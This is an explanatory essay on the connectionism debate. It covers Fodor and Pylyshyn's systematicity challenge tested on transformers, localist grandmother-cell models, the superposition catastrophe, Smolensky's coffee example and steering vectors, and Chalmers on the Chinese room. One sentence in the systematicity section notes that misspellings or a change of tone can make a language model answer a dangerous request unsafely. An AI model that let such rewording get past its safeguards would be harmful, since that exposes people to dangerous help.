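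Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), who defend the classicists in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, concede that symbol systems are systematic only "by default", since a restricted grammar needs an additional distinction that someone would have to justify. This is a fair point about simplicity, but Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked connectionists for a mechanism that enforces systematicity, and by that standard neither side has a complete explanation. The classical explanation is still better, because its simplest rules yield systematic minds, whereas a network of unstructured nodes would be systematic only by coincidence. Steven Phillips and William Wilson were dissatisfied with the appeal to defaults and used category theory, a branch of mathematics, to work out which symbolic theories have to be systematic.

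Some connectionists, including Tim van Gelder, claimed that their networks escaped the dilemma because they had structured representations that did not literally contain their parts. In *Language of Thought* (1997), the philosopher Murat Aydede replies that such networks, if they work, are symbol systems of a new kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments require representations with a combinatorial syntax and processes sensitive to it. They do not depend on whether the parts are side by side, which Aydede regards as a detail of implementation. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves allow that symbols next to each other in an expression can be scattered across physical memory, though they also write that a complex symbol literally contains its parts.

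On Aydede's definition, a network that explains systematicity through structured representations cannot escape the dilemma. But a classicist who wins this way gives up a good deal, because the mind might then have no symbols that can be picked out as separate physical pieces. On the stricter 1990 definition, a network can be systematic without being classical, provided its processes can respond to structure whose parts are not physically present. Fodor and McLaughlin doubted that they could, and Aydede thought nobody yet knew.

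### Systematicity in current networks

For a long time the usual test was to train a network on some combinations of words and try it on others. Networks often failed even when their training data were perfectly systematic. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that a small transformer had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained it on many tiny artificial languages, each with four nonsense words for coloured discs and three for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. The network received some examples from a new language as a single string and had to interpret a new expression. One colour word appeared in the examples only by itself, so the network had to combine it with the operations without having seen such a combination.

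Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They generated 100 new expressions and ran each with every pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 expressions right under every pairing and 25 under none. It had handled one of Lake and Baroni's own test expressions, but on a variant with a different colour word in one position, it was right for 46% of the pairings when the examples were in their original order. The figure was 62% if the held-out colour was green and 16% if it was yellow, although nothing in the task depends on the colour.

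The network also depended heavily on the range of its training. Its training languages had only operations that produce two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a disc once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without operations of length four, these networks could not reliably handle that length. Goodale and Mascarenhas suspect that people would do much better on these tests, but did not test people.

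Fodor and Pylyshyn have a further objection that would apply even to a network with perfect scores. Suppose every member of some population understands exactly four sentences: *a* sees *a*, *a* sees *b*, *b* sees *a*, and *b* sees *b*. A list of the four would reproduce this behaviour, but it would not explain why everyone understands all four and nobody understands only three. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for such an explanation. They never denied that a network could behave systematically, since they thought networks might implement symbol systems.

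Goodale and Mascarenhas tested one small network and some variants of it. They conclude more broadly that current networks with generic architectures neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity, but the only figure they report for a large language model is GPT-4's 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, a score that Lake and Baroni had published themselves. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the score is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

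Lake also co-wrote the fullest recent case on the other side, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), which argues that networks now also produce the behaviour once taken as evidence for symbols in the mind. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to appear in their training data. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training set shared. Griffiths and his colleagues admit that gaps remain. Misspellings or a change of tone can make a model respond unsafely to a dangerous request, which is the kind of piecemeal behaviour that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted. But people are not perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they judge whether an argument is logically valid partly by whether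 they believe its conclusion.

Transformers also differ from the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. A transformer starts from the same stored vector for "John" whether he is the lover or the loved, so it does not need separate, unrelated features for the two roles. It also applies the same weights at every position, so it can process a longer sentence without new units. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that a network, unlike a tape machine, cannot gain memory without changing its program. Both properties make systematic behaviour easier to learn, but they do not ensure it, since Lake and Baroni's network was also a transformer.

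Griffiths and his co-authors still see a role for symbols. They suggest that symbol systems describe the problem that minds and networks have to solve, and that networks describe the process that approximately solves it. They leave open whether the networks implement symbol systems internally, and the dilemma depends on that question. If the networks do, the successes of language models fit the classicist view, but if they don't, the claim that nobody has another explanation is much weaker.

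Griffiths and colleagues also think that training on data from symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code, is critical to these abilities. A classicist can reply that a model is then systematic because it learned from systematic speakers, which doesn't explain why the speakers are systematic. But children also learn from systematic speakers, so evidence from language users alone may not show whether systematicity comes from training or from a symbolic architecture. Animals without language would be a better test. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They called this an empirical question but considered the answer about as well established as any empirical claim in the field. They allowed for exceptions, such as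 an animal that responds to the shape of a predator as a whole, and expected each to have a special explanation in the animal's way of life.

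## The localist view that single units can stand for concepts

Smolensky and the classicists agreed that a network with one unit for each ordinary concept could not explain thought. Smolensky rejected such networks in hypothesis (9), and Fodor and Pylyshyn used small examples of them to argue that connectionists could not explain systematicity. Yet some of the best-known connectionist models in psychology are networks of this kind. Their defenders, the localists, argue that brains and trained networks contain such units too.

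### Models with one unit for each concept

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, who belonged to the Rochester group that Smolensky set aside, described the approach in 1982. Like McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, they reasoned that because neurons are slow, a great many units must work at once. They proposed a separate unit for each value of a property, such as each colour or each orientation of a line. Units for competing interpretations inhibit each other until one of them wins.

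McClelland and Rumelhart's interactive activation model of reading, published in 1981, also has local units. It has one layer of units for the strokes that make up letters, one for letters in each of four positions, and one for whole words. The letter units for "time" activate the word unit for "time", which then strengthens the activation of those letter units. This feedback explains why people identify a letter more easily inside a word than alone. Plaut and McClelland point out in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010) that only the connections of this one word unit hold the model's knowledge that "time" is a word. The model would lose that knowledge if the unit were removed.

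By the end of the 1990s, most connectionist psychologists preferred fully distributed models. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, argued that these psychologists underestimated the localist alternative. He defined a localist model as one that has local representations, even if it also has distributed ones. For example, a model is localist about words if each familiar word has at least one unit that responds more strongly to it than to any other word, but the same model can represent sounds or meanings as patterns over many units. Page's claim is therefore much weaker than hypothesis (9), which says that all the units of the intuitive processor stand for concepts, and an argument against (9) need not count against his claim.

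Some commentators on Page's article had practical objections. In *Localist network modelling in psychology* (2000), Leth-Steensen observed that localist models of complex behaviour need intricate structures designed by hand. *An extended local connectionist manifesto* (2000) was sympathetic to localism but criticised Page's model for not covering events, situations, actions and plans, the structured contents that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks could not represent.

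### Selective units and sole units

A unit is selective if it responds to only one thing, even if other units respond to that thing too. If a thousand neurons each respond to your grandmother and to nobody else, all of them are selective, and you could lose any one of them without forgetting her. A unit can also be the only one that responds to something without being selective for it. In the toy network for *wig* and *leg*, *lig* switches on only one hidden unit, A, but A also responds to *wig* and *leg*. Localists need selective units, but a concept can have more than one. Most localists expect many copies of each unit, so the common objection that a local code would lose a concept whenever one cell died fails against them.

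Selectivity also differs from sparseness, which depends on the share of units active for a given input. A code can be sparse without being selective if few units are active at a time but each responds to many things. A code with many redundant copies of each selective unit can be selective without being sparse.

Whether a code is local also depends on what it represents. Plaut and McClelland note that the letter layer of the 1981 model is local for letters but distributed for words, since each word activates several letter units and each letter unit is active for many words.

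### The evidence from single neurons

Bowers (2009), in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, argued that findings in neuroscience are compatible with localist models. A "grandmother cell" is a neuron that stands for one familiar person or thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea that single neurons represent things this way "seductive but naive", but some neurons are very selective. In 1969, Charles Gross and his colleagues found a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex that responded to pictures of hands. Decades later, researchers recording from patients with epilepsy found a neuron that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

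Bowers answered cases like Kudrow's by arguing that a neuron can respond to several things while coding for only one. Plaut and McClelland objected that he never defined "codes for". They suggested that he meant where the system stores its knowledge of a thing, which could be in the connections of one unit or of many. But recordings show only activity, which can be similar whether the knowledge is local or distributed. An experimenter also cannot show that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing everything. Using an estimate that each familiar item activates about 2 in every 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, researchers concluded that each neuron there responds to between 50 and 150 different items.

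The same difficulty affects evidence against localism. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee (1996) recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys and estimated that *N* such neurons could distinguish about 3 × 2^(0.4*N*) faces with 50% accuracy, a number that doubles with every two or three additional neurons. They took this as proof of a distributed code, because with one neuron for each face the number could only grow in proportion to *N*. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, replied that a neuron for his great-aunt would also respond fairly strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. Its activity would therefore help to identify faces other than the one it stands for. Page then simulated a localist network that recognised faces, each given as a list of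 50 numbers, and reproduced the pattern found in the monkeys. The monkey data therefore don't count against localism, but data of this kind can't support it either.

Plaut and McClelland object more generally that localists cannot specify which things get units. A person sees a particular piece of toast once, so no unit can already stand for it. A unit for toast in general would not capture differences between kinds of toast that sometimes matter, and more specific units would miss finer differences. If the brain stored each piece separately and recognised new toast by consulting all of them, the knowledge would be spread over many units, so the code would no longer be local.

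Bowers stresses in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the theory concerns only familiar items and that nobody proposed neurons for novel faces or thoughts. This only partly answers the objection, because people recognise a new piece of toast as toast and also notice how it differs from other pieces. But a system can have units for familiar kinds and use patterns for the differences, so the objection is strong against hypothesis (9) and weaker against Page's version of localism.

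### The superposition catastrophe

The localists' main theoretical argument concerns holding several things in mind at once, as people do when they remember a short list. Suppose four units represent four items by these patterns:

| Item | Distributed code | Local code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1000 |
| B | 0011 | 0100 |
| C | 1010 | 0010 |
| D | 0101 | 0001 |

If the network holds A and B together by adding their patterns, the distributed code gives 1111. C and D together also give 1111, so we cannot tell from the sum which pair is present. Christoph von der Malsburg called this problem the superposition catastrophe in 1986. In the local code, A with B gives 1100 and C with D gives 0011, so the pairs remain distinct.

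A network can reduce the ambiguity by favouring familiar combinations. If A and B have often appeared together in its input and C and D never have, it can interpret 1111 as A and B. But this bias makes new combinations harder to interpret correctly, whereas people can repeat unfamiliar nonsense words such as "blip, blap" after hearing them once.

### Networks trained to hold several words

Jeffrey Bowers and three colleagues tested whether this pressure produces selective units in networks that learn by backpropagation. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), they trained a network to hold several words at once, and it developed units for single letters and words. The number of these units rose with the number of words the network had to hold.

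In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) then asked whether such networks could also handle new words. Each word had a first consonant, a vowel and a last consonant, with ten options for each, making 1,000 possible words. Each of these 30 "letters", some of which were pairs such as "ea", had its own input unit. The network also had 200 hidden units, which could influence each other from one step to the next. Some networks had to repeat lists of up to nine words in order, while others only had to repeat single words. The vocabulary had either 30 or 300 words. Training on lists continued until the network could recall six familiar words about half the time, which took 3 million trials with the small vocabulary and 15 million with the large one.

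To measure selectivity, the researchers presented all 1,000 words one at a time. A hidden unit's score for a letter was the smallest gap between its activation for any word with that letter and its activation for any word without it. A score of 1 means that the unit is fully on for every word with the letter and fully off for every other word.

| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Letters with a unit scoring above 0.5 |
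|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 81% | none |
| Single words | 300 | 100% | none |
| Lists | 30 | very poor | none |
| Lists | 300 | nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 of 30 |

Bowers and colleagues explain the results by the kind of guessing described above. With 30 words, the network could interpret blends by favouring familiar words, so it failed on new ones. With 300, too many familiar lists fitted each blend, so the network developed separate units for letters and could also recall new words. Repeating all the simulations five times produced the same pattern, with an average of 12.4 units above 0.5 in the last condition and none in the others.

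Task difficulty alone does not explain the selective units. With only ten hidden units, a network learning single words from the large vocabulary needed 10 million trials, but no unit scored above 0.5. The researchers also correctly predicted which earlier models would have selective units. Two models that could recall new syllables had 18 and 12 units above the threshold, while one that failed on new letters had none. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selectivity, because the failing model represented each letter by a random pattern of five input units, while the successful ones used one input unit per letter.

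The researchers also removed selective units one at a time and tested recall of single words. On average, removing a unit for a letter made the network fail on 25% of the words containing that letter and almost none of the others. Removing one unit for "i" made the network fail on every word with an "i", but removing another with a selectivity score of 0.99 for the same letter had no effect. Removing the only unit selective for "x" had no effect either, so the network must also have represented "x" in some other way. A high score shows that a unit carries information about a letter, but not that the rest of the network depends on that unit.

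The selective units in this study stood for letters, and the network represented each word by several of them together. By Plaut and McClelland's standard, the code was local for letters and distributed for words. The researchers recorded and removed units only while the network processed single words, so they did not observe how it kept the words of a list apart. Letter units alone could not have done this, because "ban" and "cep" activate the same letter units as "ben" and "cap". Since the network could recall such lists, other units or finer differences in activation must have encoded which letters belonged together.

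Before these simulations, Plaut and McClelland had argued that parallel distributed processing does not require dense or uninterpretable codes, and that the task and the learning procedure determine how many units are active and how selective they are. The simulations are consistent with this, but they contradict the common assumption that networks generalise to new items only by using distributed codes. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, reports that some larger networks trained on one item at a time also contain selective units, so holding several items at once cannot be the only cause of selectivity.

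### Tagging and longer patterns

A network can also keep distributed patterns apart by marking each item's pattern before combining the patterns. The simplest way is to use separate units for the first and second items, so that A followed by B is 1100 0011 and C followed by D is 1010 0101. Smolensky's tensor products generalise this by multiplying each item's pattern by a pattern for its position. In other models, the units for one item fire together, then those for the next, so the two patterns are never active at once. Others store a list's order in temporary connection weights and recall one item at a time.

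Bowers and colleagues reply that these last two methods avoid the superposition catastrophe without solving it, because only one distributed pattern is active at any moment. This is true, but they accept that distributed codes can support memory for lists in this way, so if the brain uses such a method, it doesn't need selective units to remember a list. They also do not rule out a network that holds several distributed patterns at once. Transformers avoid part of the problem by giving each token its own vector, although each vector may still have to represent several things.

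The four-unit example also makes the catastrophe look more general than it is. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and a vocabulary of 100,000 words, each of which switches on a random 20 units. Five words held together switch on about 96 units, since some units belong to more than one word. The list can be recovered by finding every word in the vocabulary whose 20 units are all on. A given word outside the list passes this test with a probability of about 0.096²⁰, which is less than one in 10²⁰, so a mistake is very unlikely even with 100,000 words to check. With 50 words, about 636 units are on, and roughly ten words outside the list would pass. If each word switched on 500 units instead of 20, a list of only ten words would leave almost every unit on, and about 60% of the vocabulary would pass. Long patterns with few active units thus allow a network to hold a moderate number of familiar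 items without a unit for each.

This solution works only if the possible items are already known and their patterns are unrelated. If two random patterns are both new, their sum doesn't show which active units belong to which pattern, however long the patterns are. If the pattern for each word is the sum of the patterns for its letters, "ban" with "cep" gives the same total as "ben" with "cap", however long or sparse the patterns are. A separate unit for each word would distinguish the two pairs, but only for words that already have units. To hold several new combinations of familiar parts at once, local and distributed networks both need some way of marking which parts go together.

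## The coffee example and representations that change with context

In a symbol system, a part stays the same when it joins a larger whole. The word "coffee" has the same six letters in "cup with coffee" and "can with coffee". Smolensky argued in 1988 that the parts of a distributed pattern change with their surroundings. He built his example on a suggestion that an opponent, Pylyshyn, had made in a 1984 debate about connectionism. Pylyshyn had proposed finding the part of a network's state that stands for coffee by taking the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee.

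### Subtracting the cup

To illustrate, Smolensky imagined units for features such as "hot liquid" and "burnt odour", though he thought a real network would use finer, subconceptual features. In a simplified version, a cup with coffee switches on six units. An empty cup switches on only one of these, the unit for an upright container with a handle. Subtracting the empty cup leaves the other five, which represent coffee in the context of a cup.

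Smolensky then asked why we should start with a cup rather than a can, a tree or a man. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, quotes a later paper in which Smolensky describes the results. The can yields burnt-smelling granules stacked in a cylinder, the tree yields brown beans hanging in mid-air, and the man yields a cup with coffee.

The cosine of two patterns, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, measures how alike they are. It is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for patterns at right angles. If every active unit has activation 1, the pattern for coffee from the cup has length √5 and the pattern for coffee from the can has length √3. They share only the burnt odour, so their cosine is 1/√15, or about 0.26. The table adds the other two coffees and, for comparison, black tea.

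| Pattern left after subtraction | Active features | Cosine with coffee from the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee from the cup | brown liquid with flat top, brown liquid with curved sides and bottom, brown liquid touching porcelain, hot liquid, burnt odour | 1 |
| Coffee from the can | granules, cylindrical stack, burnt odour | 0.26 |
| Coffee from the tree | brown beans, hanging in mid-air | 0 |
| Coffee from the man | the five features from the cup, upright container with handle | 0.91 |
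| Tea from the cup | the first four features from the cup | 0.89 |

The representation of coffee obtained from the man scores highly only because it includes the cup. Subtraction gives us everything that differs between two situations, which may be more than the thing we were looking for.

One of Smolensky's two conclusions was that a pattern divides into parts only approximately. The feature "brown liquid touching porcelain" depends on both the cup and the coffee. Pylyshyn's subtraction assigns that feature to the coffee, but subtracting coffee without a cup would have assigned it to the cup.

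He also concludes that a network's context is inside the pattern itself. A symbol stays the same whatever symbols surround it, but in a network the context changes the activations that make up the pattern for coffee. We therefore can't move that pattern freely from one whole to another. Adding the pattern for coffee from the can to the pattern for the empty cup gives a pattern with four active features, only two of which belong to the original cup with coffee. The cosine between the new pattern and the original is 2/√24, or 0.41. At best the new pattern describes a cup of ground coffee.

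### Family resemblance and weak compositional structure

The coffee patterns have overlapping similarities, like members of a family, but don't necessarily all share one trait. Smolensky held that these similarities make the network treat the patterns alike, and that their approximate sameness plays nearly the same role as the exact repetition of the word "coffee" in different expressions.

Suppose a later unit has a weight of 1 from "burnt odour" and a threshold of 0.5. It responds to the coffee from the cup, the can and the man, but not to the tea or the coffee from the tree. It would need further weights to respond to coffee in all four contexts. The coffee from the cup is far closer to the tea than to the coffee from the can, yet the unit responds to both coffees and not to the tea. Whether the network treats patterns alike thus depends on which features its weights pick out, and a high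 overall cosine does not guarantee it.

In later papers Smolensky called this arrangement weak compositional structure. The whole has parts that we can interpret, but they are approximate and vary with context. He contrasted it with the strong compositional structure of his tensor products, whose parts are exact.

### Whether such parts can explain systematicity

Classical theories explain systematicity by holding that the thoughts that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John have the same parts. *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin, 1991), a reply to Smolensky that first appeared in 1990, rejected weak compositional structure partly because it can't explain systematicity this way. If the pattern for John as lover differs from the pattern for John as loved, a network might have one and lack the other. Smolensky can answer that the two patterns are similar,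 but similarity alone does not ensure that a network with one also has the other.

Fodor and McLaughlin regard any systematicity in networks as a lucky accident, because training can also produce unsystematic networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they want systematicity to follow from a theory as a matter of natural law. Matthews and Aizawa's argument suggests that classical architectures can't meet this demand either.

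Lormand, who defends the classical side, raises a different problem for parts that change with context. In a symbol system, the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts. But if "coffee" means different things in different expressions, the meaning of the part seems to depend on the whole. Lormand mentions a possible solution, which is that the part might have a stable property that, together with the context, fixes its meaning. For example, the English word "I" refers to different people when different people speak, but it always follows the rule that it refers to the speaker.

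This way out also helps explain systematicity. Suppose a network has one starting pattern for coffee and one general procedure that adjusts it to any container. The resulting patterns for the cup and the can would differ, but a network that could produce one could produce the other. The common starting pattern and the procedure would then explain the systematicity, and the final patterns would not need to share a part. Smolensky's example includes no such procedure, so it shows how the patterns might vary but doesn't explain why a mind that has one variant has the others.

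Like Chalmers, Lormand thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn generalized too quickly from local to distributed networks. He argues that two patterns can use the same units, and that when they do, a network that can form one already has the units for the other. The remaining question is whether its weights let it form both. Lormand calls this a programming problem and says Fodor and Pylyshyn gave no reason to think it can't be solved in general.

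The philosopher Andy Clark questioned whether systematicity needs this kind of explanation. In his view, part of what we mean when we say that someone can think that John loves Mary is that the person can also think that Mary loves John. A creature that could think only one of these would not count as having the thought, so it is no surprise that all thinkers are systematic. Lormand replies that we can call such a creature's state a "pseudothought", which is like a thought but lacks the required relations to other thoughts, and we still have to explain why people have so many thoughts and no mere pseudothoughts. This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, because a rule about how we use the word "thought" can't explain how brains come to satisfy it.

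### Whether the patterns mean coffee at all

Lormand also denies that the example contains any context-dependent symbols. If one active unit means "upright container" and another means "hot liquid", the two together should mean "upright container and hot liquid". On this reading, the five units left by the subtraction stand for a hot brown liquid with a burnt odour, a certain shape and a porcelain surface next to it, rather than for coffee in the context of a cup. They would mean the same in any context. Lormand argues that a symbol for a cup with coffee should also respond to a cup of dried coffee or coffee beans, and by Smolensky's own description this pattern does not.

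Lormand writes the pattern as a logical formula in which one object, *x*, is a hot liquid, has a burnt odour and touches porcelain. This gives the pattern more structure than it has. A cup of hot water beside a slice of burnt toast would also activate "hot liquid" and "burnt odour", and the set of active units doesn't show whether both features belong to the same object. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised the same objection to sets of features for John, Mary and loving. Lormand's point that the units express something narrower than coffee does not depend on the formula.

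Lormand's objection to family resemblance is harder to answer. A system could represent the hot liquid, the granules and the beans without representing them as the same kind of stuff. He argues that it needs a further symbol to group them, and asks why that symbol would not be a context-independent representation of coffee. The tea in the table supports his argument, since resemblance alone would group the tea with the coffee from the cup and leave out the granules.

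One connectionist answer is to look at a later layer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Nicholas Shea that the vehicles of content in a network are clusters of activity patterns on the hidden units, rather than individual patterns. Training might bring the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can close together in a hidden layer, even if the features feeding into that layer have little in common. Both patterns would then mean coffee because they fall in the same cluster. This keeps the representation distributed and allows some variation within the cluster. It also meets much of Lormand's demand, because a tight cluster that forms regardless of the container would be nearly context-independent.

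### Meaning as position in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland gave a more general account of what patterns mean, known as state-space semantics, in which two activity patterns are similar in meaning to the extent that they are close together in the space of possible patterns. The encyclopedia credits Clark with a related observation about distributed codes. Because related things have similar patterns, the patterns carry information about what they represent, whereas the firing of a single local unit carries no information about how its concept relates to others.

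Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that Churchland could not say when two people, or two networks, have the same concept. If their spaces have different numbers of dimensions, a position in one has no counterpart in the other. Matching the dimensions by what they stand for would assume the sameness of meaning that the theory was supposed to explain.

In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied that we should compare the distances between patterns and ignore the dimensions. Suppose one network has two hidden units and represents red as (0, 0), orange as (3, 0) and blue as (3, 4). The distances are 3 from red to orange, 4 from orange to blue and 5 from red to blue. Another network has three hidden units and represents the same colours as (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 7) and (9, 1, 7), so its distances are 6, 8 and 10. The networks have different numbers of hidden units, but their distances are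 in the same proportions, so the correlation between them is 1. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to classify colours, using different input codes and different numbers of hidden units, and found that the networks developed similar structures of distances.

Their method answers the objection about dimensions, but it relies on the experimenter to show both networks the same colours. We cannot tell from three numbers in the right proportions whether the patterns represent colours or, say, three villages along two roads, so their content must come partly from what causes them. Distance is also a matter of degree. We can use it to tell that one coffee pattern is closer to another than to a tea pattern, but not how close a pattern must be to mean coffee.

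Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argue in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* that vector representations can support definitions, relations and theories as well as record similarity. Any account of human concepts has to explain these abilities.

### Difference vectors in transformers

Transformers combine features of both sides' accounts. Each token starts from a stored vector that, like a symbol, is the same in every context. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how successive layers then refine this vector according to context, so it ends up including information about the context, as Smolensky expected. The context is also still represented outside the vector for "coffee", since "cup" and "with" have vectors at their own positions.

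Researchers can carry out Pylyshyn's subtraction on such a model by running it on two inputs that differ in one respect and subtracting the activations. If a concept has a context-independent vector, the differences from many pairs of inputs should point the same way, and adding one of them to the activations for a new input should have the same effect. If the differences pointed the same way but adding one did not have that effect, researchers would know only that the model carries the information, not that it uses it. Millière and Buckner cite a study of grammatical number in which erasing the information from a model's activations made it worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

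The difference between a language model's activations for true and false statements can change with context. In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler compared these activations in several models, using affirmative statements ("Paris is in France") and negated ones ("Paris is not in Spain"). True and false statements separated along two directions. One, *g*, tracks truth in both kinds of sentence, and the other, *p*, reverses when the sentence is negated. Subtracting the activations for false statements from those for true ones therefore gives roughly *g* + *p* for affirmative sentences and *g* − *p* for negated ones. If *g* and *p* are at right angles and equally long, the two differences are also at right angles, with a cosine of 0. If *g* and *p* are at right angles but *g* is twice as long, the cosine is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.6. A researcher who looked only at affirmative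 sentences would mistake *g* + *p* for the direction of truth, and a classifier built on it could fail on negated sentences. Isolating *g*, the part that doesn't depend on context, requires more than one kind of sentence.

Averaging over many contexts is the usual way to isolate such a part. Suppose each difference vector has length 1 and consists of a part common to all contexts plus a remainder that is unrelated from one context to the next. If any two of the differences have a cosine of 0.26, the common part has a length of √0.26, or about 0.51. Over 100 contexts the remainders largely cancel, and their average has a length of only about 0.09. The average of the differences is therefore almost entirely the common part, although that part accounts for only 26% of the squared length of any single difference. This average can look like a stable symbol even when each occurrence is mostly context.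 The common part also doesn't have to be the concept itself. The coffee from the cup and the coffee from the can share only the burnt odour, which burnt toast has too.

Researchers call an average difference of this kind a steering vector when they add it to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In 2025 Joschka Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions if they came from different types of prompt. Steering worked better when the individual differences averaged to make a vector had higher cosines with one another. In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues had found that steering vectors often carry over to new prompts, but that for several concepts they fail after a reasonable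 change of wording.

These results fit Smolensky's claim that common effects depend on what the patterns share, and they suggest that the amount shared differs greatly between concepts. A classicist could reply that the model has something like a symbol for the concepts with consistent vectors. But the experiments concern truth and tendencies in behaviour, so they are indirect evidence about concepts of things, such as coffee.

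Some of the context in a token's vector may also be easier to separate than "brown liquid touching porcelain". Millière and Buckner report work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt on how language models represent which attribute belongs to which entity. On certain tasks, the models add matching vectors to the activations for an entity and its attribute, within a dedicated part of the activation space. If a text puts coffee in the cup and tea in the can, such a model could add one vector to "cup" and "coffee" and another to "can" and "tea". The representation of coffee would then change with its container, but only by an added vector that would work equally well for any other drink.

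## Whether the processing in a network is syntactic

The coffee example was about what a pattern means. Philosophers also disagree about whether the process that turns one pattern into the next is syntactic, as the steps of a computer program are. "Syntactic" can mean three things here, which raise separate questions:

- Does the process respond only to non-semantic properties of its states, such as the shape of a symbol or the size of an activation?
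- Are the states structured expressions, with parts that the process can pick out?
- Are the items that the rules apply to the same items that carry the meaning?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine is syntactic in all three senses. It recognises an expression of the form P&Q by shape alone, the expression has parts, and the symbol A that the rule writes is also what stands for A.

Smolensky's networks also respond only to non-semantic properties. He points out that their internal processes do not depend causally on the part of the environment that a state represents, or on whether the representation is accurate. In that sense he calls them "just as formal as syntactic symbol manipulations". In the toy network for *wig* and *leg*, unit A would respond the same way even if *wig* meant nothing.

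The rules and the meanings are at different levels, however, because the rules apply to single units and a concept such as coffee is a pattern over many units. One step in a classical program, such as fetching an item from memory, may correspond to many numerical operations among units. Smolensky adds that an activation of 1 or 0 is a number, not a label that a program tests for. The network multiplies it by weights and adds up the results, and the same equations would work for an activation of 0.7.

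| System | Responds only to non-semantic properties | States are structured expressions | Rules apply to the items that stand for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical program | yes | yes | yes |
| Local network | yes | no | yes |
| Smolensky's networks of 1988 | yes | only approximately | no |
| Smolensky's later architecture | yes | yes | no |

The last column is only about concepts. The units in Smolensky's 1988 networks have finer meanings, so his rules do apply to items with some meaning.

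### Chalmers and the Chinese room

Chalmers's *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (1992) defines subsymbolic computation by the split between rules and meanings. It responds to the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. The instructions work so well that people outside think a Chinese speaker is replying. The person in the room understands none of it, and Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would not either.

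Searle's argument has three premises: programs consist entirely of syntax, minds have semantic contents, and syntax is not sufficient for semantics. He concludes that running a program is never enough for having a mind. He regards the third premise as a simple logical truth. The contents he means are internal, and a brain kept alive in a vat would still have them. Connecting the computer to cameras and a robot body therefore doesn't answer him, because this could only link its symbols to outside objects.

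Chalmers distinguishes computational tokens, the indivisible objects that a computation manipulates, from representations, the objects that carry meaning. In the programming language LISP, the basic symbol ELEPHANT is both. In a distributed network, the computational tokens are units and connections, and the representations are patterns over many units. Chalmers calls a system symbolic if its computational tokens are also its representations, and subsymbolic if the tokens lie at a lower level than the representations. By this definition, a local network is symbolic even though it consists of units and weights, and an ordinary computer simulating a distributed network is running a subsymbolic model.

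Chalmers thinks Searle's premise about syntax seems so plausible because a token like ELEPHANT has no internal structure that makes it better suited to representing elephants than apples. The programmer could relabel it APPLE throughout and the program would run as before. It does seem that no amount of moving such a token around could give it meaning. Units in a network are just as featureless, but Chalmers thinks this doesn't matter because units aren't meant to carry meaning. The patterns carry it instead, and they have a rich internal structure that reflects what they represent.

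Chalmers also argues that the premise is false as Searle states it. Whether a neuron fires depends on properties of its input signals that have nothing to do with their content, and the whole brain follows the laws of physics, so if following rules prevented a system from having meaning, brains would have none. He suggests replacing the premise with a weaker conjecture, that syntax at a given level is never sufficient for semantics at that same level. This conjecture still counts against meaning in LISP programs but not in distributed networks.

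According to Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Searle adapted his Chinese room argument to connectionism in two ways, both of which Copeland considers fallacious. In one, people who know no Chinese fill a gym and play the parts of the units. On Chalmers's account, it doesn't matter that none of them understands Chinese, since no single neuron does either. But Searle can still ask whether the whole gym understands, just as his earliest critics asked whether the whole room did. The distinction between tokens and representations does not answer that question, and Chalmers admits that it is a mystery how meaning could emerge from lower-level rules, in brains as much as in networks.

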